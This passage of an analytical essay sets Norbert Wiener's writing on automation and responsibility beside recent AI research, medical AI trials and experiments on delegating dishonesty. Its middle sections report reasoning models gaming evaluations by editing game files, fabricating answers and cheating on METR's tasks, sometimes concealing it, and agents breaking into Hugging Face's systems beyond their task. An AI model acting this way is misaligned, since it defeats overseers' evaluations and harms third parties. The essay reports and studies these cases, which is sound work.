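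Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which should make them more deferential. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −100. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it asks first, and she refuses whenever the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Asking is therefore better, even though acting at once looked worthwhile. If the robot were certain of the gain, it would expect 10 either way, and the slightest inconvenience of asking would be a reason not to ask.

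Wiener told people to be sure of the purpose before they started the machine. Russell improves on this by expecting them to be unsure and wanting the machine to take that into account. But the calculation assumes that the owner recognises a harmful action when the robot proposes it. If she only thinks she knows what she wants, as Wiener feared in 1961, she may approve an action that ruins her. She also needs time to answer, and a robot that had to stop and ask would lose the speed that made it useful.

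### What recent systems have done to win

Specification gaming is the current term for a system scoring well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. Researchers have looked for it in reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of these experiments used games, as Wiener did. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models gamed a chess task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count this among the well-publicised examples but describe it as a toy setting.

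A similar experiment with tic-tac-toe shows the behaviour more clearly. The opponent played perfectly, so a model could not beat it fairly. According to *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models cheated most often by editing the file that recorded the board, for example to remove the opponent's pieces or give themselves an extra turn. Others tried to replace the opponent with a weaker one. When told not to lose, models frequently quit the game, which satisfies the instruction exactly.

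Wiener did not expect a game-playing machine to break the rules. He wrote that a machine set to play for victory would ignore every consideration except "victory according to the rules". He could take the rules for granted because a program like Samuel's chose only among legal moves. A language model that can open and change files can do much more than make legal moves, so someone also has to specify and enforce the rules.

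Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly on the evaluation but was not what the developers or users intended. In one setting, a model had to complete a batch of written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, which checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a model acting as a customer service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

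All the leading models the researchers tested gamed the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These are no longer the newest models, and some of the tests were artificial. In one multiple-choice test, the researchers told the model which wrong answer would earn the most points, which is close to inviting it to choose that answer.

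METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into the same behaviour while estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

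| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of them robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

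METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. Most of the misbehaviour was open, which METR found somewhat reassuring. It said it might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Wiener's argument supports this concern, because a test that counts only the cheating developers detect does not penalise a model for the cheating they miss.

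In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

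The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between agents. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. The finding about motive is therefore a careful interpretation of incomplete records. If it is right, the agents treated the score as the goal and gave Hugging Face's security too little weight for it to stop them.

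### Where the literalness lies now

A strong objection to applying Wiener's stories to language models is that these models are usually good at working out what a loosely worded request means. Someone who asks a chatbot to make an email as short as possible doesn't get back an empty message, though that would be the shortest. If she asks how to raise £200 by Friday, the chatbot may suggest selling a bicycle, and it will assume she wants no harm to come to her family. Wiener thought the ability to handle vague ideas was the brain's chief advantage over the computers of his day, which were "very nearly incapable" of programming themselves to deal with them. Much of the literalness he feared came from that limitation, and language models have largely overcome it.

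The objection is right that such a system need not take every instruction literally, but it doesn't explain the behaviour in the tests. The agents in the Hugging Face case recognised that they were going outside their task, so they had not misunderstood it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the gaming substantially but did not end it. If the models had only misread what people wanted, a plain statement should have reduced the gaming further.

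A better explanation is that the literalness now lies mainly in training. Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, without any guess about what the designers meant. If a model passes a programming test by writing code that recognises the test cases, and the scorer accepts it, training strengthens that habit just as it would strengthen honest work. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic believes this is partly why Claude Sonnet 3.7 did such things after training. The flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o may similarly have come from a score that rewarded pleasing the user.

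Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this explanation on four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the tests more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. A model that had gamed 10 per cent of its tests would have risen to between 13 and 27 per cent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Gaming rose by an average of 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the explanation, because much of the training had consisted of programming and mathematics.

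Part of the increase may come from models becoming more capable. The researchers noticed that the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat, so training that makes a model more capable will raise the rate of gaming even if the model's inclinations stay the same. Models can also still take instructions too literally. A model that quits a game after someone has told it not to lose is following the instruction much as the monkey's paw would, and people who describe the scoring in their instructions may lead a model to treat the score as what they want.

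The shift from instruction to training affects who is responsible. The man who words the wish in "The Monkey's Paw" could have worded it better. Someone who gives a language model a task can also choose her words carefully and forbid the shortcuts she can think of, but she did not choose the training objective and usually cannot inspect it. The maker chose that objective and knows from published experiments that models learn to exploit such objectives. The maker therefore bears more of the responsibility for this kind of failure than Wiener's stories suggest, although a user who ignores a known weakness, or a deployer who gives the system more access than its task needs, is also partly responsible. Hugging Face had neither trained the agents nor set their task.

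## Handing the decision to a machine to escape blame

Wiener thought that people were attracted to machines partly because a machine could be blamed in their place. He expected people who used machines to be less honest than the old couple in "The Monkey's Paw", who never try to blame the paw. He led up to this charge with an account of sorcery that distinguishes a great power from its sinful uses.

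### Sorcery and simony

Wiener argues that the Church condemned the Black Mass so fiercely because its participants were close to orthodox belief, though an unbeliever sees only an obscene and meaningless ceremony. They agreed with the Church that the bread of the Mass becomes the body of Christ, that only an ordained priest can bring this about, and that an expelled priest keeps this power, though he uses it at the peril of damnation. They also agreed that the consecrated bread, the Host, can work further miracles. In Wiener's account, the magic of the Host is "intrinsically good", and the sorcerer sins by using it for his own advantage, or for any end except the glory of God.

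Simony is the buying and selling of such powers. Wiener has some sympathy for Simon Magus, who must have thought he was making Saint Peter a fair offer. He compares Simon to a captain of industry who can't understand why an inventor refuses to sell. Dante put notorious simonists deep in his Hell. Wiener says the sin has of course died out in a more rational age, then repeats the claim and asks whether it is true.

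Wiener condemns automation for profit or nuclear war as simony, but he considers the study of automata a legitimate part of human curiosity as long as people can make them, even if only in principle. He thinks people stunt their intelligence if they set fixed limits on what they may be curious about.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Church tells believers what the Host is for, whereas nobody has laid down a purpose for automatic machines. Wiener concedes that people may no longer feel bound to devote great powers to God. He still claims that anyone with a trace of moral judgement must object to using them for base purposes. Few people would disagree, but that doesn't settle which purposes are base. A baker who buys an automatic oven for personal profit may also sell his customers cheaper bread. Wiener would have to say what kind of profit he means in order to condemn it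 alongside nuclear war.

Unlike a sorcerer, who holds a Black Mass knowingly, Wiener's next character would often prefer not to know what he is doing.

### The gadget worshiper

Wiener's gadget worshiper is an engineer, or an organizer of engineering, who admires machines for the wrong reasons. Wiener had met him mostly in American business but thought he existed under communism too, because people seek power whichever system's slogans they use.

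The 1954 revised edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) describes a similar but harmless type. A prominent American engineer bought an expensive player piano, and within a week or two it was clear that he was interested in the mechanism, not the music. Wiener thought this attitude was fine in a high-school student, but in a man on whom the country's future depended, he saw it as a sign that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and too little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

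The gadget worshiper of 1964 is worse because he wants power over other people. He is impatient with human limits, especially with how undependable and unpredictable people are. Wiener says you can recognize him by his subordinates, who are meek and hard-working but useless when they have to act without him. A machine suits him even better because it is fast and accurate, never answers back, and needs no personal consideration. Wiener compares it to the manufactured workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and to the Slave of the Lamp, who never asks for a day off. Such a slave will not question his master's plans, even if they are morally doubtful.

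This last advantage comes from removing the person who would otherwise carry out the order, not from speed or accuracy. A clerk who has to type eviction notices for a hundred families can object, delay, resign or go to a newspaper. Even if she does none of these things, her employer has had to give the order to somebody who understands it. Replacing her with a machine removes this small check on the employer.

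Wiener gives the gadget worshiper another motive, the wish to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision. The worshiper can place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies he may not question, or on a device that he cannot fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity". Wiener admits that this motive is harder to establish in any particular case but believes it must play a considerable part.

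Wiener doesn't mention that managers who want an excuse can behave in the opposite way to those who want accuracy. A manager who wants accuracy has a reason to find out how often the machine is wrong, but one who wants an excuse has a reason to avoid finding out, because he could no longer claim that he hadn't known. He may also buy a device because nobody understands it, which would make it a poor purchase for a manager who wants accuracy.

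### Lots, orders and blank cartridges

Wiener's examples of people trying to avoid responsibility are brief, and most have nothing to do with machines. In one, shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide which of them to eat first, which means nobody has to name a victim. They may draw lots simply because it is fair. But they have still decided that somebody will die, and one of them has to do the killing.

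He also mentions an old magical vow to sacrifice the first living creature one sees after a safe return. The best-known case is in the Book of Judges. Jephthah promises God that if he wins a battle, he will sacrifice whatever comes out of his door to meet him, and his daughter comes out. He had chosen a procedure that could pick her, even though he did not pick her himself.

In a firing squad, some soldiers receive blank cartridges. If one rifle in five has a blank, each soldier has an 80 per cent chance of having fired a live round, yet each can tell himself that he had the blank and doubt that his shot killed the prisoner. He still knows that he agreed to shoot and that he was prepared to fire a live round when he pulled the trigger.

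Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, said at his 1961 trial in Jerusalem that he had obeyed orders. The judges rejected this defence. His case differs from the lots and the blank cartridges because his superiors were people who could deserve blame. But they could be fully guilty without making him any less guilty.

Wiener's remaining example is the official who presses the button in the "next (and last) atomic war". Wiener writes that this official, whichever side he serves, will "unquestionably" salve his conscience in this way. The official can point both to his orders and to a machine that has chosen the moment. But Wiener has no evidence for "unquestionably", because he is predicting the private thoughts of a man in a war that has not happened.

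Wiener gives a more sympathetic case a few pages later, though he doesn't connect it to the gadget worshiper. At dinner, he heard a group of doctors discuss a radical attack on old age. He found the idea terrifying, above all for the doctors. If medicine could prolong life indefinitely, letting anybody die would become somebody's decision. Doctors already made such decisions quietly in rare cases, for instance by leaving pneumonia untreated in an old man with inoperable cancer. If almost every death required one, patients might come to see each doctor as their eventual executioner. Wiener then asks what would happen if people left decisions like these to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine".

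A doctor who wanted a machine's help with such a decision would not resemble Eichmann. She might want all her patients to be treated alike, and also feel relieved that the choice was no longer hers. When the wish to avoid blame is mixed with a good reason like fairness, even the person who has the wish may not notice it.

### The whirlwind passage

Wiener had made a stronger statement ten years earlier in the tenth chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he contrasts American optimism with the Greek sense of tragedy. In the tragic view, Prometheus suffers for bringing people fire, and punishment also comes to those whose only crime is ignorance. Wiener writes that someone with this sense of tragedy would not calmly hand a machine the choice between good and evil "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice".

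He then compares decision-making machines with the monkey's paw and the bottled jinni. A machine that cannot learn is like the paw, because it carries out its orders literally. A machine that learns is like the jinni, because nothing obliges it to make decisions that people would have made or would accept. He warns that a man who does not realize this and throws his responsibility onto a machine, "whether it can learn or not", will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind". By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too.

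This is the wording of the 1954 edition. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint, the historian Steve Heims writes that it differs significantly from the 1950 edition, although several chapters are essentially unchanged. Wiener did revise the tenth chapter, since it describes devices that others developed after the first edition appeared. The sentence about the whirlwind can therefore be safely dated to 1954, but anyone quoting it as Wiener's view in 1950 would need to check the earlier edition.

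The image comes from the prophet Hosea, who says of Israel that they have sown the wind and shall reap the whirlwind. It combines the claim that a person who gives a decision to a machine remains responsible for it with the claim that he will suffer for it. These don't always go together. A company whose machine ruined thousands of strangers would be responsible even if it lost no money. The parents in "The Monkey's Paw" suffer terribly for a wish that few people would blame them for making. The moral claim is in the remark about "full responsibility", and the whirlwind mostly adds a threat.

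Wiener counted organizations as machines when they use people as "cogs and levers and rods". It hardly matters, he writes, that these parts are flesh and blood. He lists bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations among the machines to which people entrust their decisions. He had been thinking about a review of *Cybernetics* that Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, published in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would make the state the best-informed player in every contest, able to offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The danger was that some people would use it to control the rest, or that politicians would govern by methods as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had invented them.

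If Wiener is right about organizations, people were avoiding responsibility in this way long before computers. A clerk in a large office can say that the rules gave her no choice, and her director can say that he never saw the file. Unlike the people in an army or a corporation, who can still refuse, a computer has no conscience to overcome.

### The argument set out

Wiener never puts his claim in the form of an argument. It can be reconstructed from the two books as follows:

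1. A person who lets a machine make a decision has made a choice of his own, which is to let it.
2. He knows, or could find out, that the machine may decide in ways that he would not accept.
3. People are responsible for the kinds of harm that they could expect from their choices, unless somebody who can answer for the decision has taken it over from them.
4. A machine cannot answer for a decision.
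5. So he is responsible for the harm that the machine's decision does.

Wiener states the second premise outright in 1954, and the fourth fits his reply to Dubarle that such machines are "helpless by themselves". The argument depends mostly on the third, which he never defends. The first is true of the director who buys the machine but may be false of an employee who comes to work and finds that it now makes her decisions.

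The 1964 book supplies even less of this argument, because it is mainly about a motive. Wiener says the gadget worshiper wants to avoid responsibility, but people can want to avoid responsibility they never had. Suppose a hospital has one bed left and two equally sick patients. A doctor who dreads choosing between them tosses a coin, and the patient who loses dies. She acted partly to spare herself, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. Conversely, a hospital might buy a diagnostic machine with good intentions, never check its results, and be to blame when it misses a cancer. Wiener's remarks about motive can warn us whose reasons to distrust, but they cannot show who is responsible.

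Wiener also writes as if one person made the machine, bought it and acted on its advice. He introduces the gadget worshiper as an engineer, then describes him as a master choosing his subordinates, and takes his main examples from people who are themselves subordinates, such as Eichmann and the soldiers. But the maker knows most about how the machine works, the buyer decides what to use it for, and the official who acts on its advice may be the only one who can still refuse when it gives a bad answer. Eichmann blamed the people above him, whereas a master with a mechanical slave blames something below him. An official can blame a machine with a reputation for objectivity in both ways, because he may own it as a tool and still obey it as an authority.

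Wiener was clearer about the maker's responsibility when he wrote about himself. In a letter published in 1947, he refused to give a researcher at an aircraft company a paper that could help in the design of guided missiles. He wrote, as quoted in Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement*, that publishing information about a weapon made it "practically certain that the weapon will be used", and that he therefore had a serious responsibility for choosing whom to tell. Although he would not have pressed any button himself, he thought the official's guilt did not excuse a scientist who could see what the official would do.

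Wiener also thought that good intentions did not excuse the scientist. Heims recalls his disagreement with his former teacher, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called mathematics a harmless and innocent occupation. Wiener answered that a mathematician could be innocent "in his inner soul" and still be as dangerous as an armourer. This reply is hard to reconcile with Wiener's attack on the gadget worshiper, which depends on the worshiper having a bad motive. It suggests that Wiener really judged people by what they could foresee.

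### What nobody could foresee or stop

That standard leads to the main objection to his argument, because a learning machine may do things that nobody could foresee or stop.

Suppose the keeper of a reservoir lets a learning machine operate the gates. For two years it does better than she did. One night it opens them in dry weather, for reasons nobody can later work out, and the water drowns a family camping downstream. She was asleep, and could not have predicted the machine's decision even if she had been awake. If responsibility depends on what she could foresee and control at the moment of the harm, she is not responsible for the deaths.

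Wiener could best reply, as he could about makers, that the keeper would be at fault for starting a process she could neither predict nor stop. Her helplessness that night would then be part of the reason to blame her.

The reply is stronger because machines can be made predictable in some respects. In 1954 Wiener distinguished a preference, which makes some behaviour likely but allows other behaviour, from a constraint, which permanently fixes part of the behaviour. He wrote that if the designers of a learning chess machine do not build in the rules as constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. With the rules built in, it can still learn tactics. The makers of the reservoir's machine might likewise have let it learn when to open the gates but set a fixed limit on how fast the water could rise. If they could have done this and did not, the drowning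 was at least partly within their control.

But the reply condemns too much. A doctor who gives an injection also starts a process that she can't stop, and she can't predict which patient will react badly. Nobody blames her if trials have shown that the drug saves far more people than it harms. So starting a process that one can neither predict nor stop is wrong only when there isn't a good enough reason, and judging the reason requires comparing the alternatives. If human keepers opened the gates wrongly three times in a thousand and the machine once, refusing to use the machine would also lead to deaths.

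With this correction, the argument works best for nuclear war, the case that worried Wiener most. A doctor can rely on trials and a reservoir keeper on two years of records, but the planners of a nuclear war had no such evidence that a machine would choose the moment to act better than a person. If it chose badly, they would have no second chance.

The correction also weakens the threat in the whirlwind passage. Suppose two officials start identical machines with equally little reason to trust them, and only one machine causes a disaster. If the fault lies in the decision to start the machine, both officials are equally at fault, although only one will face the whirlwind. The argument also gives no grounds for blame in the cases behind the supposed responsibility gap, where somebody had good reason to trust the machine.

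### Experiments on the motive

Wiener admitted that the wish to avoid blame was hard to establish in any particular case. Experimenters can test for it more easily because they can give many people the same decision and change only how it is handed over.

In an early experiment without machines, reported in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to another participant. They measured blame by letting people punish those they held responsible. Delegating shifted the blame, and the researchers concluded that this could be a powerful reason to delegate. The experiment is good evidence that the motive exists, but the choice was delegated to people who could be punished, and nobody can punish a machine in any way that matters to it.

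Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, examined what people ask of machines in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, a participant sees the roll of a die and reports the number, and higher reports earn more money. If the payment is proportional to the report, someone who always reports a six earns 6 units a roll, about 71 per cent more than the average of 3.5 for honest reports.

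Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. The researchers varied how explicit the instruction had to be. Participants could write a rule saying what to report for each roll, so anyone who cheated had to spell out the lie. They could choose examples for the machine to learn from, or set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit and leave the machine to work out what to report.

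About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported for themselves, about 75 per cent when they wrote rules, and between 12 and 16 per cent when they only set a goal. Participants also asked for cheating more often when they chose examples for the machine. Those who set a goal of profit never had to ask for cheating explicitly, but they could hardly have misunderstood their request, because the only way to earn more than the true rolls allowed was to misreport them.

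This matches Wiener's description of a man who prefers a device that he need not understand too closely. However, the experiment does not show that people chose a machine to escape blame. The preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports the same effects whether people chose to delegate or had to, and those who had to cannot have picked the machine as an excuse. The result is better evidence that a vague instruction makes people more comfortable with dishonesty when they delegate to a machine.

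The setting differs from Wiener's cases in other ways. The sums were small and no identifiable person lost money, so participants were probably protecting their opinion of themselves rather than preparing a legal defence. Because the control included a setting for profit, they may also have thought that cheating was allowed. These figures are a poor basis for estimating how many generals or hospital managers would behave in the same way.

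The project also compared how machines and human agents responded to instructions in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues found that people did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. The agents' responses differed much more, with machines far more likely than humans to carry out completely dishonest instructions.

Because of that difference, replacing human agents with machines can increase cheating even if people's requests stay the same. Suppose that 30 people in every hundred ask for a fully dishonest report. If human agents obey 40 per cent of such requests and machines obey 90 per cent, human agents will produce 12 false reports and machines 27.

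The strongest experimental support is for a remark Wiener made almost in passing, about the slave who never gives his master a questioning glance. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, points out that AI systems already recommend whom to hire and fire and can fill out people's tax forms. A human assistant doing these jobs might refuse to go along with a lie.

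Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the machines from complying with requests to cheat, and found that adding a prohibition that named the particular kind of cheating reduced compliance but usually did not end it. A maker who knows this has some responsibility when the machine complies. That does not reduce the responsibility of the person who asked for the profit, since he knew it would have to come from cheating.

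## Wiener's remedies and the human place in the system

Wiener did not want people to give up automatic machines. He adapted the Gospel saying about God and Caesar, telling readers to render to man what is man's and to the computer what is the computer's. He meant this as a rebuke both to gadget worshipers and to those who think every mechanical aid to thought degrades people. His practical advice is scattered through the fifth and sixth chapters.

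### What Wiener asks of makers

The lesson of "The Monkey's Paw" is to state a machine's purpose carefully, but Wiener also wanted people to be able to take over from the machine. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over the steering if he found himself heading for a tree.

The handle helps only if the rider notices the tree in time. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. A rider who needs two seconds to look up, understand the danger and act can avoid a tree 40 metres away but not one 20 metres away. So the handle depends on another of Wiener's requests, that the feedback should pass through people while the machine is still working. For example, the owner of the bottle factory could have saved his business with a weekly count of unsold bottles.

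Makers also have to learn how people use what they have made. Wiener discussed this with Gordon Raisbeck of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little and concluded that predicting how people will use an invention is often harder than inventing it. He called this a learning problem for the machine and society together, which suggests that a maker's work doesn't end when the machine is sold.

Finally, Wiener thought that people must sooner or later revise the goals of homeostasis, the biological term he uses for the way a body or a society keeps itself steady. When hunger and disease killed many children, it made sense to tell people to be fruitful and multiply. Once medicine kept more children alive, the same advice led to overpopulation, which he called by far the most serious danger of his time. That judgement has needed revising, because the growth rate of the world's population peaked within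 a few years of the book and has since fallen by more than half.

Wiener had made this argument in 1961 in the Soviet journal *Voprosy Filosofii*, where he objected to rigidity in Russia and elsewhere. The editors printed his article beside a considerably longer one that criticized it from a Marxist standpoint. He thought Americans would have reacted almost as strongly if he had published it in the United States first. But he doesn't explain who should have the power to revise a machine's goals, which matters because a manager who relaxes a safety limit whenever it proves inconvenient is also revising them.

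### Failsafe devices

Engineers in Wiener's day had great hopes for failsafe devices, which are designed to do no harm when they break down. For example, Wiener wrote that if a pump has to fail, it is often much better for it to empty itself of water than to explode under pressure. He considered this method legitimate and useful against a particular danger that engineers understand.

A failsafe device has little value against a danger that nobody has recognized. The designer of a pump has to know that pressure is the threat. If the pump cools a reactor, losing the water may be the disaster, and a designer who had thought only about explosions would have made that loss more likely. Wiener was most concerned about remote dangers that could exterminate the human race. He thought only a very careful study of society would reveal such a danger before it arrived. He therefore wrote that failsafe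 devices might be necessary but were "most emphatically" not a sufficient precaution.

A failsafe device also does nothing until something breaks. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner while working perfectly, and a war machine with the wrong definition of victory may never malfunction. The handle in the car is more useful here, because the rider only has to see the tree in time and be able to steer. He doesn't have to predict the tree or know why the car is heading for it.

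### The artificial hand

Wiener studied how people and machines divide work by looking at systems that contain both. A man with a wooden leg is a simple example, but Wiener found artificial hands much more interesting. Someone who loses a hand at the wrist keeps most of the muscles that moved it, because they are in the forearm. When he tries to close his missing fingers, these muscles still contract and produce small electrical signals. Electrodes pick up the signals, and transistor circuits amplify and combine them to control battery-powered motors that move the artificial fingers.

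Wiener belonged to a group working on such limbs, and he reported that hands made in Russia had already allowed some people to return to work. He also wanted the hand to give its wearer a substitute for touch. Pressure gauges in the fingers could control vibrators on the skin of the stump, and the wearer could learn to interpret the vibrations.

The artificial hand meets nearly all of Wiener's demands. Nobody has to state its purpose in advance, because the wearer decides what it should do each time he tenses a muscle. If he squeezes an egg too hard, he can feel it and loosen his grip. Someone who uses a machine to translate her letter into Danish gets no such feedback if she can't read Danish, so she can't tell whether the translation is bad.

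### The translator's critic

The United States and Russia each wanted to know what the other was saying, and neither had enough translators. Wiener thought no existing translation machine should be trusted when anything important depended on the result. A learning machine might do better, but it would need a test of its performance. The normal test of a translation is whether its readers get the same impression as readers of the original, and no machine could apply that test.

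Wiener suggested a simpler test with two independent machines. One translates an English text into Danish, the other translates the Danish back into English, and somebody who knows English judges whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. If one machine turns "left" into the Danish for "right" and the other makes the same mistake in reverse, the English will come back correct even though the Danish is wrong. Independent machines are less likely to make matching errors, but two with the same faulty dictionary could still do so.

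Wiener saw no prospect of formal rules good enough to replace a human judge of translations, so he wanted an expert translator to criticize the machine's work and teach it through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence for her to choose from. In time it might learn enough to work without her, except for an occasional refresher course. But the translation office would still need an expert linguist, who might handle much more text with the machine's help.

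Wiener thought this was the best anyone could hope for. He was right to doubt the rules, since modern translation systems learn mainly from examples. But he was too pessimistic about the results. Every day, people now read machine translations that no linguist has checked.

### Training on human judgements

Developers of language models also use human judgement where they have no adequate rule. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These people do much the same work as Wiener's critic choosing between versions of a sentence, and the language model can later run without them.

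Wiener's critic is an expert who checks the translation before anyone relies on it. The people who compare a language model's answers may know little about the subject, and they usually judge samples, not the answer that a particular user will receive. The model also learns from a prediction of their preferences, and may find answers that score well without being good. Even an accurate prediction will reward flattery if people tend to choose flattering answers.

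In medicine, researchers have begun to automate the critic as well. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, a language model that learned to grade medical answers from a small number of physicians' examples. The accompanying benchmark contains 9,217 scored responses from seven studies. Leading models used as judges without this training often disagreed with physicians and with each other.

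In *First, do NOHARM*, a preprint they later extended, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader from general-purpose models. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with three physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.78. A grader this good is nearly at the stage where Wiener would let the teacher leave. It would still need his refresher course, because it will keep applying the medical judgement of 2026 after medicine has changed.

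### Doctors, machines and the two together

Wiener thought that his remarks about translation applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine could pick out facts for the doctor to use, but he saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis without her. He predicted that a "closed, permanent policy" of leaving diagnosis to the machine would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths. His advice fits what *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone.

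Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 American doctors, giving each up to six written cases. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered with conventional resources, then consulted the AI and could change their answers. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

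| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor after seeing the AI's analysis | 85% |
| Doctor first, then revised with the AI | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working with the AI clearly beat conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors made the AI's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them.

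Some doctors did worse after consulting the AI. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8 per cent). Yet nearly all participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's supposedly independent opinion often followed the doctor's, which makes its agreement a poor reason for more confidence. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 per cent when it had not.

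Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial in April 2026, with cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, for a total of 606 plans. Plans scored higher for including actions that specialists considered appropriate and leaving out harmful ones, with severe errors counting 24 times as much as mild ones.

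The doctors did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the GPT-5.4 advice they received, so the doctors did have something to add. The automatic grader may have exaggerated the gap, because it often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it.

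These results count against Wiener's advice that a doctor should complete every diagnosis, at least for written cases. But in such cases somebody has already gathered the facts, and a real patient may not mention the important symptom until a doctor asks. Neither trial tested the other part of his warning, about a permanent policy. A machine that diagnoses better than doctors this year could still do great harm if nobody corrected it as diseases and treatments changed.

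*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in JAMA, rejects the view that doctors using AI will provide the best care. Its co-author Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invests in AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

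Having a doctor review a machine's answers could lower their accuracy. Suppose the machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. The doctor corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the right answers, which is 45 cases, so accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 per cent. If the machine is right with probability p, and the doctor always replaces a wrong answer she overrules with the right one, her review raises accuracy only if she is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold is 9 when the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and 99 when it is right 99 per cent of the time.

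The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 errors she corrected would have killed the patients, and the 45 she introduced led only to unnecessary blood tests, her review was well worth having.

### Approval without checking

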